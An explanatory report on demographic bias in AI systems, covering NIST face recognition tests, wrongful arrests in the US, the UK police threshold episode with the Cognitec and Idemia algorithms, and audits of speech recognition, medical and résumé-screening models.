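NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a set of slides updated in December 2025, gives a made-up example with two groups. The gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. Two different women falsely match once in 100,000 comparisons, two different men once in 10 million, and nobody matches across the sexes. For a person who is not in the gallery, the chance of a false match is then roughly the gallery count multiplied by the rate:

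- for a woman, 20,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.2
- for a man, 80,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 0.008

If an operator searches for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are not in the gallery, it gets about 200 false alarms for women and 8 for men, although women are the minority in the gallery. The total number of false alarms depends on whom the operator searches for, who is in the gallery and how often the algorithm mistakes one person for another, and only the last is a property of the algorithm.

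Some developers had avoided the gap by 2019. Grother and colleagues found no detectable difference in false positives between groups for several one-to-many search algorithms, including one from the French company Idemia. NIST (2019) said in its announcement of the study that the most equitable search algorithms were also among the most accurate. Developers did not have to give up accuracy to get similar error rates across groups, at least in that test.

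Progress since then has been uneven. By 2022 NIST was publishing a score that divides the highest false match rate of any group by the geometric mean of the rates for all groups, so a score of 1 means the rates are equal. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reported that the scores in July 2022 ranged from slightly over 6 to over 300, while the equivalent scores for false negatives were almost all between 1 and 2. Two months later Idemia said its newest algorithm had near-identical false match rates across groups, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms*.

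In the December 2025 slides, current algorithms differ widely in how much their false positive rates vary between groups. One algorithm's rate in searches was at most three times as high for any group as for East European women. Another falsely matched East Asian women about 200 times as often as East European women. Part of that difference arose because the gallery contained 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women, which gave East Asian women over three times as many chances of a false match. Adjusting for this would bring the ratio nearer 60. The gaps are wider when groups are also divided by age. Another algorithm falsely matched pairs of different Nigerian women over 65 in about one in 72 comparisons, compared with about one in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35.

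NIST updated its one-to-one results again in September 2026. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported that the leading algorithms had changed places but the disparities persisted. NIST has used different photographs, groups and measures over the years, so its figures do not give a clear trend. They do show that a buyer can choose an algorithm with a small gap, but may get one with a very large gap without checking.

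### Is the training data the cause?

In NIST's 2019 study, the best evidence for a training-data cause comes from the results for East Asian faces. Most algorithms had high false positive rates on these faces, but a number of algorithms developed in China had low ones, sometimes lower than on white faces. Every algorithm processed the same photographs, so the contrast cannot be due only to lighting, to cameras or to East Asian faces being inherently harder to tell apart. The difference must come from how the companies built their algorithms, and the Chinese developers probably trained on more East Asian faces.

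The link to training data is an inference, because Grother and colleagues had not seen the developers' training data and used each developer's location as a stand-in for its racial mix. A Chinese company may also have tuned and tested its algorithm on East Asian customers, which could also have lowered the false positive rate. The researchers did not retrain any algorithm or try to explain its results.

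NIST has since become more willing to name a cause. *FRTE Demographics*, a NIST web page that summarises the results, says under-representation in training data can produce a false positive gap. In its December 2025 slides, NIST more bluntly attributes the gap to developers not training on diverse data and not training their algorithms to equalise false positive rates. The first problem calls for data-stage mitigation and the second for training-stage mitigation, but NIST's tests cannot show how much each contributes. Other researchers have tested the data explanation directly by retraining networks on balanced sets of faces.

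Image quality is a better explanation for false negatives. In the 2019 mugshots, Black people had the lowest false negative rates of any group, but in the border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher false negative rates. Police take mugshots with a set-up designed to photograph all skin colours well, whereas border officers work quickly and in worse light. A camera that underexposes dark skin loses detail that the algorithm uses, and one fixed at the wrong height photographs very tall or short people at an awkward angle. The comparison isn't perfect, because the mugshots recorded race and the border photographs recorded birthplace. Grother and colleagues also warned that the mugshot result might partly reflect how many years separated each pair of pictures.

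Poor photographs can also cause false positives. In *Face Recognition*, a June talk, Grother (2026) showed that an image of 32 by 24 pixels can receive a high similarity score against a different person's face, and that false matches become more common as the head turns away from the camera. But the large gaps in NIST's tests appear in good frontal portraits, so they can occur without poor photographs. Poor photographs may widen or narrow the gap, depending on the algorithm, and NIST says researchers do not yet fully understand how. The effect of poor photographs matters for police searches, which often start from a frame of security video.

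Some of the differences may come from the faces themselves. False positives occur mainly because two people look alike, and most algorithms can't tell identical twins apart however good the picture. Apple warns that Face ID is more likely to confuse children under 13, whose features may not have fully developed. More photographs of children might help an algorithm tell them apart, but there is less reason to expect this gap to close completely than the gap for East Asian adults, which some developers have already closed.

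### Wrongful arrests in the United States

By January 2025, The Washington Post had identified at least eight people whom US police had wrongly arrested after a face recognition search. The New York Times later reported the case of Trevis Williams, whom New York police arrested in April 2025, which brings the count to at least nine. The true number is probably higher, because police reports often leave out the use of face recognition and defendants who never learn of a search cannot complain about it.

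The first case to become public was that of Robert Williams, a Black man from the Detroit area (no relation to Trevis Williams). In 2018 someone stole watches from a shop in Detroit. Michigan State Police searched a database that included driving licence photographs for a match to a still from the shop's security video, and found an old picture of Williams. The resulting document said that it was only an investigative lead, not probable cause for an arrest. Detectives showed his picture in a six-photo line-up to a security contractor who had seen the video but not the theft. The contractor chose Williams, and in January 2020 Detroit police arrested him in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours.

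The software did put forward the wrong man, but wrong candidates are normal in this kind of search. Police in the United States have traditionally run face searches without a threshold, so the system returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, perhaps 50, however poor the resemblance. If the culprit is not in the gallery, every candidate is innocent, and the false positive rate is 100% for every group. Grother and colleagues conclude that differences between groups in an algorithm's false positive rate are therefore immaterial in these searches. The result depends on how well people check the list, and they cite evidence that people are often poor at comparing unfamiliar faces. British police, by contrast, have used a threshold, which they raised and then lowered.

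A line-up is also a weak check on a face search. The search returns someone who resembles the person in the video, so a witness who remembers that person, or has only watched the video, is likely to choose the lookalike. Detectives may take the witness's choice as independent confirmation, even though both identifications rest on the same resemblance.

In several other cases, police had information that should have ruled the suspect out. Michael Oliver, whom Detroit police arrested in 2019, had tattooed arms, and the man in the video did not. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her for a carjacking in 2023, although nobody had described the woman involved as pregnant. Trevis Williams was about eight inches taller than the man the victim described.

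Most of the people in the known cases are Black. This could be because the algorithms confuse Black faces more often, because police searched for more Black suspects, or because their galleries contained a disproportionate number of Black people. NIST's hypothetical example shows that the number of false matches depends on all three, so nine arrests cannot establish how much each contributed. An algorithm that confuses Black faces more often could still contribute in a search without a threshold, for instance by giving an innocent Black candidate a higher score that makes a detective more confident in the match. Nobody has published the search records that would show how often this happens.

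It is also hard to judge the algorithm's role from the supplier's name. Michigan's system used components from the Japanese company NEC and the American company Rank One Computing. NIST's 2019 study listed an NEC algorithm among the most accurate NIST had tested, but police may have been using an older one. Grother lists the continued use of outdated algorithms as a risk and recommends replacing them regularly.

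Detroit settled Robert Williams's lawsuit in June 2024 for $300,000 and changed its rules. Its police may no longer arrest someone based on a face search, or a search followed by a line-up, without independent evidence linking the person to the crime. The city also agreed to review earlier cases where officers had used face recognition to get an arrest warrant. These measures apply at deployment, and they would have protected Williams whatever faces the developers had trained the system on.

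## A UK police face search: a threshold raised, then lowered

British police search for faces in the Police National Database, which pools records from forces across the UK. An operator submits a still from a security camera, phone, doorbell or social media post. The software compares it with about 19 million custody images, which are photographs of people police have detained, and scores each one for similarity. It lists only the images that score above a threshold, so a search can return nobody, unlike the American searches without a threshold. The operator checks the list by eye and passes any likely match to the investigating officer. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), forces run about 25,000 searches a month, and officers must treat a match as intelligence and find other evidence before they act on it.

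The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, buys the algorithm from the German company Cognitec. It added face searches to the database in 2013 and updated the algorithm in 2021. In the ministry's own tests the next year, the algorithm produced seven times as many correct matches as before, but also more false positives for women than for men, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The Home Office commissioned an independent test in the winter of 2023.

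### The test of Cognitec's algorithm

The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, tested version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, the version in the police database, and reported the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It photographed 401 volunteers, who were teenage police cadets and extras from acting agencies, in custody-style portraits and more casual pictures, including selfies. The volunteers included 98 Asian people, mostly of Indian, Pakistani or Bangladeshi background, 111 Black people and 168 white people. The gallery to be searched held about 180,000 real custody images from London's Metropolitan Police, with roughly 30,000 in each of six groups of Asian, Black and white women and men.

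It then ran 3,513 searches with another picture of the same volunteer in the gallery and 3,914 without one. In the 3,914 searches without one, anyone the software returned was a false positive. The test's false positive rate is the share of these searches that returned at least one person, whereas NIST's one-to-one rates are based on single comparisons between two photographs.

With no threshold, the top candidate was correct in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, and the result was near-perfect for every group. But a search without a threshold always returns somebody, even when the person isn't in the gallery. The table shows the results at three thresholds, with the laboratory's percentages converted into counts. False matches are per 1,000 searches without a true match in the gallery, and missed matches are per 1,000 searches with one.

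| Group | False, 0.80 | False, 0.85 | False, 0.90 | Missed, 0.80 | Missed, 0.85 | Missed, 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 31 | 87 |
| Asian | 40 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 8 | 21 |
| Black | 55 | 6 | 0 | 8 | 32 | 131 |
| Black women | 99 | 12 | 0 | 6 | 20 | 99 |
| Black men | 4 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 47 | 170 |

At a threshold of 0.8, the software rarely misses anyone, but its false matches fall almost entirely on searches for Asian and Black people. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removes every false match but adds missed matches unevenly, with the software finding the right person for 98% of Asian, 91% of white and 87% of Black volunteers. Black women have by far the most false matches at 0.8, while Black men have the most missed matches at 0.9.

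At a threshold of 0.85, the software produced almost no false matches on these photographs and missed Black and white people about equally often. The laboratory found that the remaining differences in false matches were not statistically significant.

At a threshold of 0.8, the differences between white volunteers and the other two groups were far too large to put down to chance, but the exact ratios are much less certain. The white rate of 0.04% corresponds to about one false match in the whole test, so one more would have roughly doubled it. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, and the margin of error on their 9.9% rate runs from about 5% to 15%.

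The apparent size of the gap also depends on the threshold and on whether one compares ratios or counts. At 0.8, Black women's false positive rate was about 100 times white women's, a figure that news reports repeated. At 0.7, it was less than five times as high (71.6% against 14.9%), but the difference between the two groups grew from about 98 false matches per 1,000 searches to 567.

### Who is harmed by a false match

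The submitted photograph usually shows an unknown suspect. If the suspect is not in the database, the software may return someone else whose old custody image looks similar. Police may then investigate that person, while the suspect loses nothing and may benefit. Most wrong candidates belong to the same demographic group as the suspect, so a high false positive rate in searches for Black women mainly puts other Black women under suspicion.

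When the search misses a match, the police lose a lead and a victim's case may go unsolved, but no one in the database comes under suspicion as a result. The accuracy gap that remains at 0.9 therefore does less harm to innocent people than the gap at 0.8.

The database includes people who have never been convicted of a crime. Police wrongly arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, in 2021 after someone attacked him on a night out. They released him without further action but kept his picture. A face search later matched that picture to a burglar in Milton Keynes, a city he had never visited.

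Who appears as a wrong candidate also depends on whose photographs the police submit. The laboratory estimated each group's share of the top wrong candidates at a threshold of 0.7. With equal numbers of photographs from each group, Black women made up 37% of these candidates and white men 4%. When the laboratory weighted the photographs to match arrest figures, Black women's share fell to 9% and white men's rose to 29%. White men were still under-represented, since they accounted for 69% of those arrests. Asian men were over-represented, accounting for 7% of the arrests and 27% of the candidates.

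That calculation used the laboratory's balanced gallery. The real database contains whomever the police have detained and is about 100 times larger, so false positive rates at a given threshold could be considerably higher in practice, and the increase could differ between groups.

### One month at the higher threshold

The Home Office had draft findings by March 2024, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament, *Police* (Jones, 2026). Police chiefs learned of the bias that September. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold, then reversed the order the following month. Wilding and Boffey reconstructed the episode from the council's documents.

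The higher threshold cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, the number returning a possible match would fall from 14,000 to 3,500. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave them results of limited benefit. According to the council's documents, the change significantly reduced the impact of bias by race, age and sex, but also significantly damaged operational effectiveness.

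Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, replied that convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights and might not survive a legal challenge. He also pointed out that incorrect matches waste police time. A shorter list may therefore be more useful to the police if most of the missing names were wrong.

The published figures can't show how many of the lost matches were correct, because the council counted possible matches, which may be the culprit or a stranger. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 reduced correct matches only from 99% to 92%, whereas the possible matches police received fell by three-quarters. One explanation is that most of the lost candidates were innocent. Another is that blurred stills from security cameras give even true matches low scores, so the higher threshold removed many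 real suspects. To distinguish between these explanations, police would have needed to follow up a sample of the excluded candidates and record how many were the right person. That record would have been a better basis for the decision than the number of leads.

The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold police now use. The Home Office's *Summary* puts the rate of correct matches at the operational setting at over 99%, a level reached in the laboratory's results only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower. This suggests that police are using a setting at which the test found large gaps in false positives. The *Summary* also says the problem arises "in a limited set of circumstances", which is hard to reconcile with gaps that appeared at every threshold the laboratory reported from 0.8 down to 0.7.

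More recent figures suggest that searches have not become more selective. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article from a company that sells face comparison software, cites a count by police inspectors of 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. The police chiefs' earlier figure was 56%, but the inspectors may have counted differently, so the rise does not prove that anyone lowered the threshold further.

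Few outsiders knew about this at the time. Ministers heard of the bias in October 2024, and the Home Office published the results in December 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, learned of the bias only the week before publication. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called this disappointing, given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and police.

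### The Idemia replacement

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from Idemia, whose software had also done well in NIST's tests. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) repeated the Cognitec test with the same volunteers and almost the same gallery. The algorithm ranked the correct person first in all 3,513 searches with a true match. On Idemia's own scale, the lowest score for a true match was 3,981 and the highest for a wrong person was 3,051, so any threshold between them produced no errors for any group.

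Gaps reappeared outside that range. The next table compares Idemia and Cognitec at thresholds that give them roughly similar overall error rates, which is fairer than comparing Idemia at its best setting with Cognitec at a poor one.

| | All | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, Cognitec (0.8) | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| False positives, Idemia (2,212) | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
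| Missed matches, Cognitec (0.9) | 8.1% | 8.7% | 2.1% | 13.1% |
| Missed matches, Idemia (8,640) | 10.0% | 10.3% | 4.8% | 14.9% |

Even when Idemia made about as many false positives as Cognitec, its false positives were spread much more evenly across ethnic groups, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Its advantage on false positives therefore does not come only from a better choice of threshold. Its missed matches at a very strict threshold were about as uneven as Cognitec's, but on the laboratory's photographs, police would have no reason to set such a strict threshold.

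Results could differ on security footage, because the volunteers' faces were large and mostly sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. The laboratory warns that image quality can shift the scores of both true and wrong matches, so police may have to adjust the threshold. On poor stills, and with 19 million images instead of 180,000, the scores of true and wrong matches could overlap. Police would then again have to choose between false matches and missed ones, although the false matches would probably be more evenly spread than under Cognitec's version 5.5.

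Police may not be using the new algorithm yet. The Home Office planned to test it in operation in early 2026 and expected it to enter service that year. But in November 2026, police inspectors reported that the face search algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, which suggests that forces were using Cognitec's software during the inspection.

A newer version of Cognitec's software might also have helped. The company had already reached version 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec told the publication that its upgrades since version 5.5 had significantly reduced bias, but Cognitec sells the software, and the laboratory did not test the later versions.

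### No test of the training data

The laboratory measured the output of both algorithms. It did not examine Cognitec's or Idemia's training photographs or retrain either system. The Saudi newspaper Okaz reported that the laboratory had traced the bias partly to a training database with far more pictures of white British people, but the laboratory's report contains no such finding.

As with NIST's results for East Asian faces, the two algorithms performed differently on the same photographs, which suggests that the difference comes from how the companies built them. Representation skew in Cognitec's training data is a plausible cause, but a different training objective or network could also have contributed.

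The police were using a finished product, so they could only change the threshold, replace the algorithm or rely on people to catch its mistakes. After the council restored the lower threshold, the police relied on people to catch the mistakes.

### Human review as a safeguard

The Home Office defends its continued use of the system by saying that no match leads directly to an arrest. A trained operator and an investigating officer must both look at the pictures, and police reissued their training and guidance after the test. The laboratory deliberately left this human check out of its evaluation, so its results don't show whether reviewers remove the bias.

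Even good reviewers might not remove the racial disparity. If they rejected nine out of ten wrong candidates, whatever the candidate's race, the number of searches with a false match remaining at a threshold of 0.8 would fall from 55 to 5.5 per 1,000 for Black people and from 0.4 to 0.04 per 1,000 for white people. Far fewer innocent people would come under suspicion, but Black people would be affected as disproportionately as before. To close the gap, reviewers would have to reject a larger share of the wrong candidates who are Black or Asian than of those who are white.

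In practice, some officers did not carry out the checks properly. His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, reported on retrospective face searches in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) quotes the inspectorate's finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some did too little to corroborate a match before acting on it, and in a small number of cases officers relied so heavily on the result that they took inappropriate action. Inspectors also found that users had submitted blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, which made reliable matches less likely.

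In 2025 the inspectorate had itself urged forces to "fully exploit" these searches and to check available images against the database before closing any investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. More searches give the human reviewers who serve as a safeguard more wrong candidates to reject. Ben Russell, who leads on face recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, welcomed the 2026 report's recognition of the technology's "exciting possibilities" and said police remained committed to using it ethically and proportionately.

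Choudhury's arrest shows how both checks can fail. Wilding and Booth reported in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that police handcuffed him at home and held him for almost 10 hours. He offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary. He said the man in the footage looked about ten years younger, with lighter skin, a bigger nose and no beard. Thames Valley Police apologised for the distress but denied the arrest was unlawful, saying officers had made their own visual assessment after the software returned the match. The force had told Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology".

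According to Choudhury, the officers who came to interview him said they knew he was not the suspect after comparing his picture with the footage. A careful comparison before the arrest could apparently have prevented it. The case cannot show that the algorithm's racial gap caused the mistake, because false matches happen to people of every group.

By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests after database searches, according to the council's documents. That was weak evidence that human review was working, because forces had to recognise and report their own mistakes. The minister, Jones, had said that the inspection would examine whether the bias had affected people. Inspectors found that police did not always log their face searches, according to CaraComp. Without those records, no one can count how many people the police investigated because of a false match, or compare the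 numbers by race. The government has since announced new safeguards and an independent watchdog for police use of the technology.

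## Audits of medical, speech and hiring systems

Audits of face recognition suggested that bias came mainly from uneven representation of groups in the training data. Speech recognition probably has the same problem. In medicine, the labels are often a more likely cause, and language models that screen job applicants have learned from text about an unequal labour market. Like auditors of face recognition, auditors in these fields rarely see the training data, but some have designed tests that rule out particular explanations for the bias.

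### Speech recognition

Auditors measure speech recognition by its word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words the person said. If someone says "and my mother was a teacher" and the software writes "and my brother was teacher", it has changed one word and dropped another, so the rate is two in six, or 33%.

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They selected 2,141 clips from each group with similar lengths and similar mixes of age and gender. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, and all five systems had a large gap. At least half the words were wrong in 23% of the Black speakers' clips, compared with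 1.6% of the white speakers'.

Speech systems of that time generally combined an acoustic model, which interprets sounds, with a language model, which estimates which words are likely to follow one another. Koenecke and colleagues first checked whether the Black speakers' words could explain the gap. The systems' vocabularies contained 98% to 99% of the words that either group used. The researchers also tested three public language models as substitutes for the companies' own. These models predicted the Black speakers' words slightly better on average, although they assigned a much lower probability to "he a pastor" than to "he's a pastor".

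The team then compared 206 short phrases, such as "and my mother was a", that a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said. The error rate was still about twice as high for the Black speakers, so the systems must have had trouble with pronunciation, rhythm or pitch. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the likely cause was too few recordings of Black speakers in the training data. The tests support this inference, but the team did not examine or change any company's training data.

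Poor sound quality could also raise the error rate. Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024), in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, tested OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper on the archive that had supplied Koenecke's recordings of Black speakers. The word error rate was 56% for taped interviews from Princeville, North Carolina, but 29% for a documentary that filmed Princeville residents with professional equipment. Koenecke and colleagues had used Princeville tapes too, so their average may overstate the gap. But the gap also appeared in their digital recordings, where the median error rate was 31% in Washington, DC, against 15% and 18% at their two Californian sites.

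Error rates also varied with dialect. Many of the Black speakers used African American English, which has its own regular pronunciation and grammar. The median error rate was only 20% in Rochester, New York, where the speakers used the fewest features of the dialect.

All of Koenecke's white speakers lived in California and all the Black speakers in the East, so regional accents might have contributed to the gap in error rates. Scott, Liang and colleagues avoided this problem in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) by using speakers from Washington State who all read words from a list. Across four commercial systems, the average error rate was 20% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers, though IBM's system did equally well on both groups. The study had only four speakers in each ethnic group, and the team ran the tests in 2022.

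*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) is the newest retest by race. It covers nine downloadable models, run on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading from the same set of sentences. Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group in every model, and the difference from white speakers was statistically significant in eight. The table compares two of these models with the most and least accurate systems from 2020.

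| System | Study | Black speakers | White speakers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Koenecke and colleagues | 45% | 23% | 2.0 |
| Microsoft | Koenecke and colleagues | 27% | 15% | 1.8 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | Ginjala and colleagues | 10.3% | 9.4% | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | Ginjala and colleagues | 8.5% | 2.8% | 3.0 |

Errors have fallen since 2020 partly because the test was easier, as people speak more clearly when they read aloud than in conversation. Of the two newer models, Qwen made fewer errors for Black speakers, but its ratio of Black to white speakers' error rates was far worse because it made so many fewer errors for white speakers.

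Some newer speech recognition models, including Qwen, use a large language model to turn sound into text. Ginjala and colleagues tested whether the language model's training on mostly standard written English would widen the racial gap in accuracy, and found that it did not. This fits Koenecke's conclusion that the main problem was in how systems processed the sound of speech.

Newer systems have not reliably closed the gaps between accents either. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings, mostly of people who speak English as a second language. The gap between standard English and the worst-recognised accent narrowed significantly in only two of the eight sets. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the developers' own reports on these systems took any account of accents, and developers who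 don't test for accent gaps can easily release a new version that widens them.

Several teams have tested the link to training data by fine-tuning a speech model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) used a dialect classifier to select recordings of African American English and fine-tuned a recogniser on them, which cut the relative disparity by 38.9%. Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) also reduced the gap by fine-tuning on Black speech, but did not eliminate it. Li and colleagues' fine-tuned Whisper improved on the interview archive, but its error rate on the documentary rose from 29% to 82%, so the improvement did not carry over to other recordings of the same community. A shortage of suitable recordings very probably contributes to the gap, but adding some has so far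 been only a partial remedy.

Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, studied two features of the dialect, the shortening of words such as "test" to "tes" and the omission of "is" or "are". Larger or better-trained versions of a speech recognition model made fewer errors overall, but the extra errors associated with these features did not consistently decrease. Mojarad and Tang suggest that developers choose training examples containing the features that cause errors, instead of adding dialect recordings indiscriminately.

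Transcription errors can affect later judgements about the speaker. Ezema and colleagues studied software that transcribes tutoring sessions and then rates how the tutors teach. The software rated Black tutors' teaching talk higher than white tutors' when it worked from human transcripts, but not when it worked from automatic ones.

*Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) tested four speech systems on patients talking to visiting nurses in New York, and all four were less accurate for Black patients. The median word error rate for Amazon's general system was 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients, according to *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*, a review of the field. The transcripts came from only five Black and five white patients, so one person with a voice that was unusually hard to transcribe could have changed the result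 considerably.

### Healthcare costs as a measure of need

The clearest case of label skew in practice is an algorithm that used healthcare costs as a proxy for need, although it was not a deep learning system. American hospitals used this commercial product to choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital, along with the algorithm's scores and the costs it was trained to predict.

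The American health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. Among patients whose scores were high enough for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the proportion of Black patients among those chosen for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

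The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an audit that compared its predictions with actual costs would have found nothing wrong. The researchers discovered the problem because they also had a measure of health. They then worked with the manufacturer to have the algorithm predict a combination of health and cost. This reduced the disparity by 84%, with no need to add more Black patients to the data. Few audits establish a cause this firmly, because few auditors can see the labels and try different ones.

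### Missed diagnoses in chest X-rays

The labels are a less certain cause in medical imaging. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained their own deep networks on three public collections totalling 707,626 X-rays from 129,819 patients. The team measured how often the networks answered "no finding", meaning no disease, for patients whose records listed a disease. A hospital that used such a network to decide whom doctors should see first would move these patients down the queue.

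In the collection from a Boston hospital, the network missed disease more often in women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Only this collection had data on race and insurance. Miss rates were often higher still for patients in two of these groups. The results for age and sex were similar in a collection from Stanford, but in the third collection men and patients over 80 had the highest miss rates. That collection had few patients over 80 and came from a research hospital that admits only people with an illness it is studying.

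Representation skew is a poor explanation for the gap between men and women, because women supplied 48% of the Boston X-rays. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues think the disparities probably come from the labels. Software produced the labels from doctors' reports, and doctors are known to underdiagnose some of the same groups. Nobody had checked whether the software was equally accurate for every group. But the team did not correct the labels and retrain the networks, so label skew remains a hypothesis. The test labels came from the same reports, so they could also have hidden part of the gap.

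Differences in base rates could also produce some of these gaps. A faint shadow on an X-ray might usually mean disease in an 80-year-old but rarely in a 19-year-old. A network that learns this will give the 19-year-old a lower score for disease. With one threshold for everybody, it will miss a larger share of the young people who are ill, even if all the labels are correct. The results are consistent with this, because a "no finding" was more likely to be right for younger patients than for older ones. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that the rate of missed disease should be equal anyway, since a sick person who is sent home loses treatment whatever their group's base rate. Other researchers have tested the effect of representation more directly by retraining networks on X-rays with altered sex ratios.

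More recent models can learn from X-rays paired with doctors' written reports, without a separate label for each disease. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) audited one such model, CheXzero, in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*. On 666 X-rays, it detected three conditions about as accurately as three radiologists, or more accurately, but the share of cases it missed varied more between demographic groups than theirs did. The correct answers also came from radiologists, which may have made the three radiologists look somewhat more accurate than they were.

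Yang and colleagues examined 48 kinds of finding in a larger Spanish collection. Miss rates differed by more than 5 percentage points between men and women for 31 of them, and by more than 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 for 45. Removing the disease labels had not removed the disparities. The reports may have the same omissions that would have skewed the labels, although the audit did not test this.

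CheXzero's internal representation of an X-ray also contained information about the patient's race. A simple classifier that used this information to identify Black patients scored 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while radiologists did little better than guessing. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could explain the missed diagnoses, although the result doesn't show that the model uses race when it assesses disease.

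### Skin disease on darker skin

Skewed representation is easier to see in dermatology. The main public collections of skin images contain far too few pictures of dark skin, according to *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions*, a 2026 review.

In *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set*, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) built a test set of 656 images with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy. All three algorithms they tested were worse at separating malignant from benign conditions on the darkest skin than on the lightest. On a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect), the algorithm trained on HAM10000, one of the most widely used public collections, scored 0.72 on the lightest skin and 0.57 on the darkest.

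*Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, another 2026 review, notes that fine-tuning on diverse images reduced the gap. This is better evidence that training data caused the gap than an audit alone can give. But Daneshjou and colleagues also found that dermatologists were less accurate on dark skin when judging from photographs. Developers often rely on such judgements to label training images, so a collection with many images of dark skin could still have label skew.

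Later studies have mostly found that diagnosis is more accurate on lighter skin. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a 2025 analysis that combined 18 studies, found the same tendency. It also found that accuracy fell substantially when the images came from smartphones or community clinics.

Auditors usually classify skin with the Fitzpatrick scale, the same six types Buolamwini and Gebru used for faces. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a review from October 2026, points out that the scale was not designed as a general measure of skin tone and that researchers have questioned how repeatable its ratings are. If two people put the same patient in different categories, the audit's comparison between light and dark skin becomes less precise.

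### Language models that judge applicants and speakers

Auditors of hiring systems look for unequal treatment, because no laboratory test can establish who deserves a job. They give a model the same résumé under different names and see whether the result changes. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, used more than 500 résumés and 500 job descriptions from nine occupations. The three models they tested turned each document into a list of numbers and ranked the résumés by how closely they resembled a job description.

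The models significantly favoured names associated with white people in 85.1% of the comparisons and names associated with women in only 11.1%. Each comparison covered a whole set of résumés, so these percentages measure how consistently the models favoured a group, not how large its advantage was. The results also varied with how common a name was in a large body of text, which is some evidence that the training data played a part. Historical skew is also plausible, since the models learned from text about a labour market that treats these groups unequally, but the audit could not separate it from the effect of name frequency.

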